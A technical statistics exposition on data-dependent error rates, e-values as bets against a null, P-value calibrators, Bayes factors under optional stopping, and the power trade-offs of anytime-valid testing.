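Birnbaum wanted a measure of evidence that would rarely mislead, and a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses fixed in advance partly achieves this. James Berger and his colleagues built on the likelihood ratio by designing tests whose reported error rate varies with the data and equals a posterior probability. Others generalized it to the e-value, which also limits how often results are misleading.

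### Error rates that depend on the data

Neyman's error rate is the same for a z of 2 as for a z of 10 because it averages over all the data that lead to rejection. Berger's example shows how poor such an average can be. Each of two observations is equally likely to be θ + 1 or θ − 1, where θ is unknown. If they differ, their average is exactly θ. If they agree, the investigator guesses θ is one less than their common value and is right half the time. Her overall success rate is 75%, but once she has the observations she knows whether the relevant figure is 100% or 50%. Both are long-run frequencies, so a frequentist can report whichever applies.

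Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994), in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*, applied this idea to tests of one simple hypothesis against another. Berger's later version calculates a P-value for each hypothesis, p₀ for the null and p₁ for the alternative, and rejects the hypothesis with the smaller P-value. Results with the same larger P-value, called S, count as equally strong evidence, whichever hypothesis they favour. The investigator reports how often the test errs among results with the S she observed.

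For the 50 observations with z = 1.96 and a rival mean of 0.4 standard deviations, the one-sided P-value is 0.025 under the null and 0.193 under the rival, so the test rejects the null. Only one other result has the same S, a z of 0.87, which swaps the two P-values and leads the test to accept the null. If the null is true, a z near 0.87 is 4.7 times as common as one near 1.96. Among results with this S, the test therefore rejects a true null 1/(1 + 4.7), or 18%, of the time, and this is the error it reports. The reported error would be 0.44 for a z of 1.5 and 0.011 for a z of 3. Neyman would report 0.079 for all three z values.

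The likelihood ratio against the null is also 4.7, so 0.18 is the null's posterior probability at even prior odds. The two always agree. A P-value is uniformly distributed when the hypothesis it tests is true. Where the test rejects the null, S is p₁, so its density is 1 under the alternative and 1/B under the null, where B is the likelihood ratio against the null. Where the test accepts the null, S is p₀, and its density under the null is 1. For a given S, the probability of rejecting a true null is therefore

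(1/B)/(1/B + 1) = 1/(1 + B).

The reported error does not depend on the stopping rule. In *Testing Simple Hypotheses*, Wolpert imagines a reader who is told only that investigators stopped after 20 observations with an average of 0.7. With a standard deviation of 1, a null mean of 0 and a rival mean of 1, the conditional error is 0.018, whatever made them stop. (Wolpert prints the average as −0.7, which does not fit his answer.)

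The weak point is the choice of S. Wolpert gives a more general version that matches the Bayesian answer for any prior odds. For odds of ten to one in favour of the null, it pairs z = 1.96 with z = −1.40 instead of 0.87, and the reported error rises from 0.18 to 0.68. Both error rates are correct long-run frequencies, so choosing S has the same effect as choosing a prior. Subhash Lele, one of the commentators on Berger's paper, asked how to choose among such statistics. Berger answered that his choice is the one that brings the schools into agreement. He had also found that some alternatives behave absurdly. For example, conditioning on the smaller P-value gives an error rate that approaches one third as the evidence against the null becomes overwhelming.

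Another commentator, Nancy Reid, thought the agreement amounted to Fisher acknowledging that Jeffreys was right. Mayo objected that the method does not keep error rates small, which was Neyman and Pearson's aim. Berger replied that he calculates his error rates from the sampling distribution alone. That is true, but the sampling distribution does not determine which S to use.

*Unified Frequentist and Bayesian Testing of a Precise Hypothesis* (Berger, Boukai and Wang, 1997) extended the method to a point null with a composite alternative. With the original normal prior, the 50 observations give p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.22. The test therefore rejects the null and reports a 52% chance of error. Berger considers such data inconclusive and would let an investigator report that no decision was reached. A frequentist who adopts this test will consider P = 0.05 to be evidence as weak as a Bayesian does.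 Berger concedes that the method seems to work well only with even prior odds, and that attempts to extend it to more than two hypotheses have failed.

### A likelihood ratio as a bet

An e-value is the observed value of a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. The likelihood ratio of any fixed rival to a point null qualifies, because its expected value under the null is

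Σ p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1.

An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so the limit on misleading likelihood ratios also applies to e-values. If the null is true, the e-value will be 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, explain e-values as bets against the null. A ticket costs $1 and pays the e-value in dollars, so a buyer cannot expect a profit if the null is true. With a rival mean of 0.4, the ticket for a single observation x pays exp(0.4x − 0.08), which is 92 cents if x is 0 and $1.38 if x is 1. An investigator who starts with $1 and reinvests everything after each of the 50 observations ends with $4.70, which is the likelihood ratio.

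A researcher betting against the null hypothesis can stop whenever she likes, since no stopping rule makes a fair or unfavourable game profitable on average. She can also start a new study because the last one looked promising, and multiply the two e-values. P-values do not allow this. In an example from Chugg and colleagues, a trial with 50 patients gives P = 0.1, and the researchers' boss pays for 30 more. If they would extend the trial whenever the first P-value fell between 0.05 and 0.15, and then calculate an ordinary P-value from all 80 patients, they would reject a true null 6.5% of the time instead of 5%. Even if they never extended the trial, the original P-value would be invalid because they would have extended it after a different result.

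If the null allows several distributions, the investigator can imagine a separate game against each one. Her e-value cannot exceed her smallest winnings across these games, because its error guarantee must hold whichever distribution is true.

### Placing the bet beforehand

The ratio of 6.8 for the 50 observations is not an e-value, because the investigator chose the rival hypothesis to fit the data. The ratio's expected value under the null is therefore infinite. The null's density is proportional to exp(−z²/2) and the ratio grows as exp(z²/2), so their product is constant and its integral over all z diverges.

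A rival hypothesis fixed in advance can't fit the data better than the best-fitting one, so its e-value can reach 20 only if z is at least 2.45 (P = 0.014). At that minimum z, it reaches 20 only if the rival is exactly 2.45 standard errors from the null. An e-value that averages the likelihood ratios for two rivals, one on each side of the null, needs a z of at least 2.72 (P = 0.0066). Grünwald and colleagues note that their e-value for this problem is a two-sided version of Johnson's test, and the P-value it requires is close to his threshold of 0.005.

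The next table shows how much the e-value for the 50 observations depends on the bet.

| Bet placed before seeing the data | E-value at z = 1.96 | z needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A mean of 0.4 | 4.7 | 2.47 |
| Half on 0.4 and half on −0.4 | 2.3 | 2.72 |
| The original normal prior | 0.92 | 3.18 |
| Everything on P ≤ 0.05 | 20 | 1.96 |

A ticket that pays $20 if P is 0.05 or less and nothing otherwise has an expected payoff of exactly $1 under the null hypothesis, so its payoff is an e-value. Chugg and colleagues show that every e-value is at most a likelihood ratio comparing some alternative with the null, and they find that alternative by multiplying the null's density by the e-value and rescaling. For this ticket, the alternative is the null distribution with everything between −1.96 and 1.96 removed. P = 0.05 seems to be strong evidence here because the null is compared with a distribution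 that nobody believes data come from.

They describe a more useful bet of this kind. If the program zip can shorten a string of supposedly random bits by 10 bits, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. This is good evidence that the bits are not random, but nobody would conclude that they came from the distribution implicit in zip's code. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis but not necessarily for the alternative used to construct the bet, and a small e-value may only mean that the bet was poorly chosen.

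Critics object that a measure of evidence should not range from 0.92 to 20 for the same data and the same null. Chugg and colleagues sympathize, but reply that P-values also depend on a choice of test statistic and Bayes factors on a prior. Most researchers in the field choose the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of their money if a stated alternative is true. For two simple hypotheses, that bet is the likelihood ratio. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) explains that maximizing power instead sometimes gives an e-value of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by e-values from later studies. Chugg and colleagues admit that statisticians agree less about the growth criterion than frequentists do about power.

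### Converting P-values

A researcher who has only a P-value can convert it with a function called a calibrator. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that any non-negative, decreasing function of p will do if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One family is

κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

For κ = ½ and P = 0.05, the e-value is 2.2. Chugg and colleagues misprint the exponent as 1 − κ, which would give 0.11 and make larger P-values stronger evidence against the null than smaller ones.

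The researcher has to choose κ before seeing the data. If she picks the best κ afterwards, she gets 2.46, the Bayes factor bound of Sellke and colleagues. Vovk and Wang warn that this bound is not a valid e-value, and its expected value under the null is infinite. The bound is still useful as a ceiling for a single study, but researchers should not multiply it across studies. Over a series of true nulls, the product would grow by about 16% per study in the long run. Averaging over all values of κ gives a valid e-value without having to choose one κ.

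| P-value | E-value with κ = ½ | E-value averaged over κ | Best κ chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 53 |

Converting a P-value to an e-value loses a great deal of information. Vovk and Wang prove that the best general way to convert an e-value back to a P-value is to take its reciprocal, so P = 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2 and then returns as P = 0.45. Three independent studies with P = 0.05 give a combined e-value of only 11, whereas Greenland and Rafi's method gave a combined P-value of 0.006 for the same studies. The combined e-value, however, remains valid even if the researchers ran each study only because of the previous one's result.

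### When a Bayes factor is an e-value

A Bayes factor against a point null, such as the 0.92 from the 50 observations, is an e-value if the analyst fixes the alternative's prior in advance. It remains valid under optional stopping as long as the prior does not change with the sample size. Bartlett's proposal to narrow the prior as the sample grows gives a valid e-value at any fixed sample size, but an investigator who keeps sampling will eventually reach a Bayes factor of 20.

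For a composite null, most Bayes factors do not meet the definition. Their expected value is 1 when averaged over the null's prior, but it can be far higher for particular values that the null allows. For example, suppose the null is that the mean is 0 or less, the alternative's prior is the positive half of the original normal prior, and the null's prior is the mirror image of that half. For the 50 observations, the Bayes factor against the null is about 37. If the true mean is exactly 0, however, its expected value is above 50, and an investigator who kept sampling would be certain to push it past 20.

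Grünwald and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, each prior on the alternative has a matching prior on the null that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. In this example, the matching prior puts all the null's probability at exactly 0, and the Bayes factor drops from 37 to 1.8. Casella and Roger Berger had objected to concentrating the probability this way because it favours the null. A frequentist who wants protection under optional stopping has a reason to accept it even without believing that the mean is exactly 0, because 0 is the value within the null that is hardest to distinguish from the alternative.

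Some common Bayes factors for composite nulls are e-values without any adjustment. In the t-test, the null hypothesis that the mean is 0 is composite because the standard deviation σ is unknown, so many distributions satisfy it. If both hypotheses use a prior proportional to 1/σ for σ, the Bayes factor is an e-value, even though that prior does not integrate to 1. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) warns that error control under optional stopping can fail outside such special cases.

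### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues compare P-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values on 21 criteria taken mostly from the frequentist, likelihoodist and Bayesian traditions. Nine of the criteria show the main differences. In this comparison, the likelihood ratio compares two simple hypotheses, and the Bayes factor uses a prior that expresses the analyst's own beliefs.

| Criterion | P-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor | Every e-value | At least one e-value |
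|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means the same at every sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can test a hypothesis without a rival | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits long-run error rates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is coherent | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Favours the truth as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combines results that may be dependent | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
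| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Ignores why a study stopped | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Bayes factors control error rates when the null is a point hypothesis, but not in general. The likelihood ratio fails the coherence criterion only because that criterion concerns composite hypotheses, for which the ratio is not defined. Extending it to them by using the best-fitting parameter value in each hypothesis makes it coherent but removes its automatic limit on error rates.

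One of the criteria missing from the table is that evidence should not depend on how data that never occurred would have been measured. An old puzzle about a voltmeter illustrates it. An engineer measures some electron tubes with a meter that reads no higher than 10, and every reading is below 10. A statistician calculating a P-value still has to allow for higher readings that the meter would have cut off. If the engineer had a second meter ready for high readings, the P-value changes, even though she never needed that meter. If the second meter turns out to have been broken, the P-value changes back. The likelihood ratio is the same in all three cases. Chugg and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether e-values can meet this criterion outside the simplest cases.

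Chugg and colleagues warn readers not to treat the list as a scorecard, because the criteria do not carry equal weight even within the traditions that endorse them. Some criteria also conflict, since frequentists want a measure that can test a hypothesis on its own, while likelihoodists deny that evidence can work that way. The last column is especially easy to misread, because the e-value that meets one criterion may fail another. One general method divides the alternative's likelihood by the highest likelihood the null allows. It gives coherent e-values, but when the alternative is simple, the fastest-growing e-value is always at least as large, is often larger, and can be incoherent. They still point out that e-values in general meet more of the criteria than any other measure that handles composite hypotheses.

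### Lost power

An investigator who requires an e-value of 20 will miss some effects that an ordinary test would detect. Suppose the true mean is 0.4 and she has chosen that value as the rival hypothesis. With 50 observations, a one-sided 5% test detects the effect 88% of the time. The e-value reaches 20 only 64% of the time if she checks it once at the end, and about 74% if she checks after every observation. With a single check, she would need about 95 observations to reach 88%.

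The loss is larger if the bet fits the true effect badly. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which a fixed-sample test had power of 0.90 and a test based on e-values had only 0.44. The paper proposes predicting, as the data arrive, what the planned fixed-sample test would decide. This raised the power to 0.91, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than originally planned.

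The comparison at a fixed sample size doesn't count the observations saved by stopping early. In preliminary experiments with the t-test, Grünwald and colleagues found that e-value tests with early stopping needed about as much data as the standard test. E-values are therefore most attractive when data arrive gradually or later studies depend on earlier ones. In a single study whose size is fixed in advance, they require more data to provide a protection that the investigator doesn't use.
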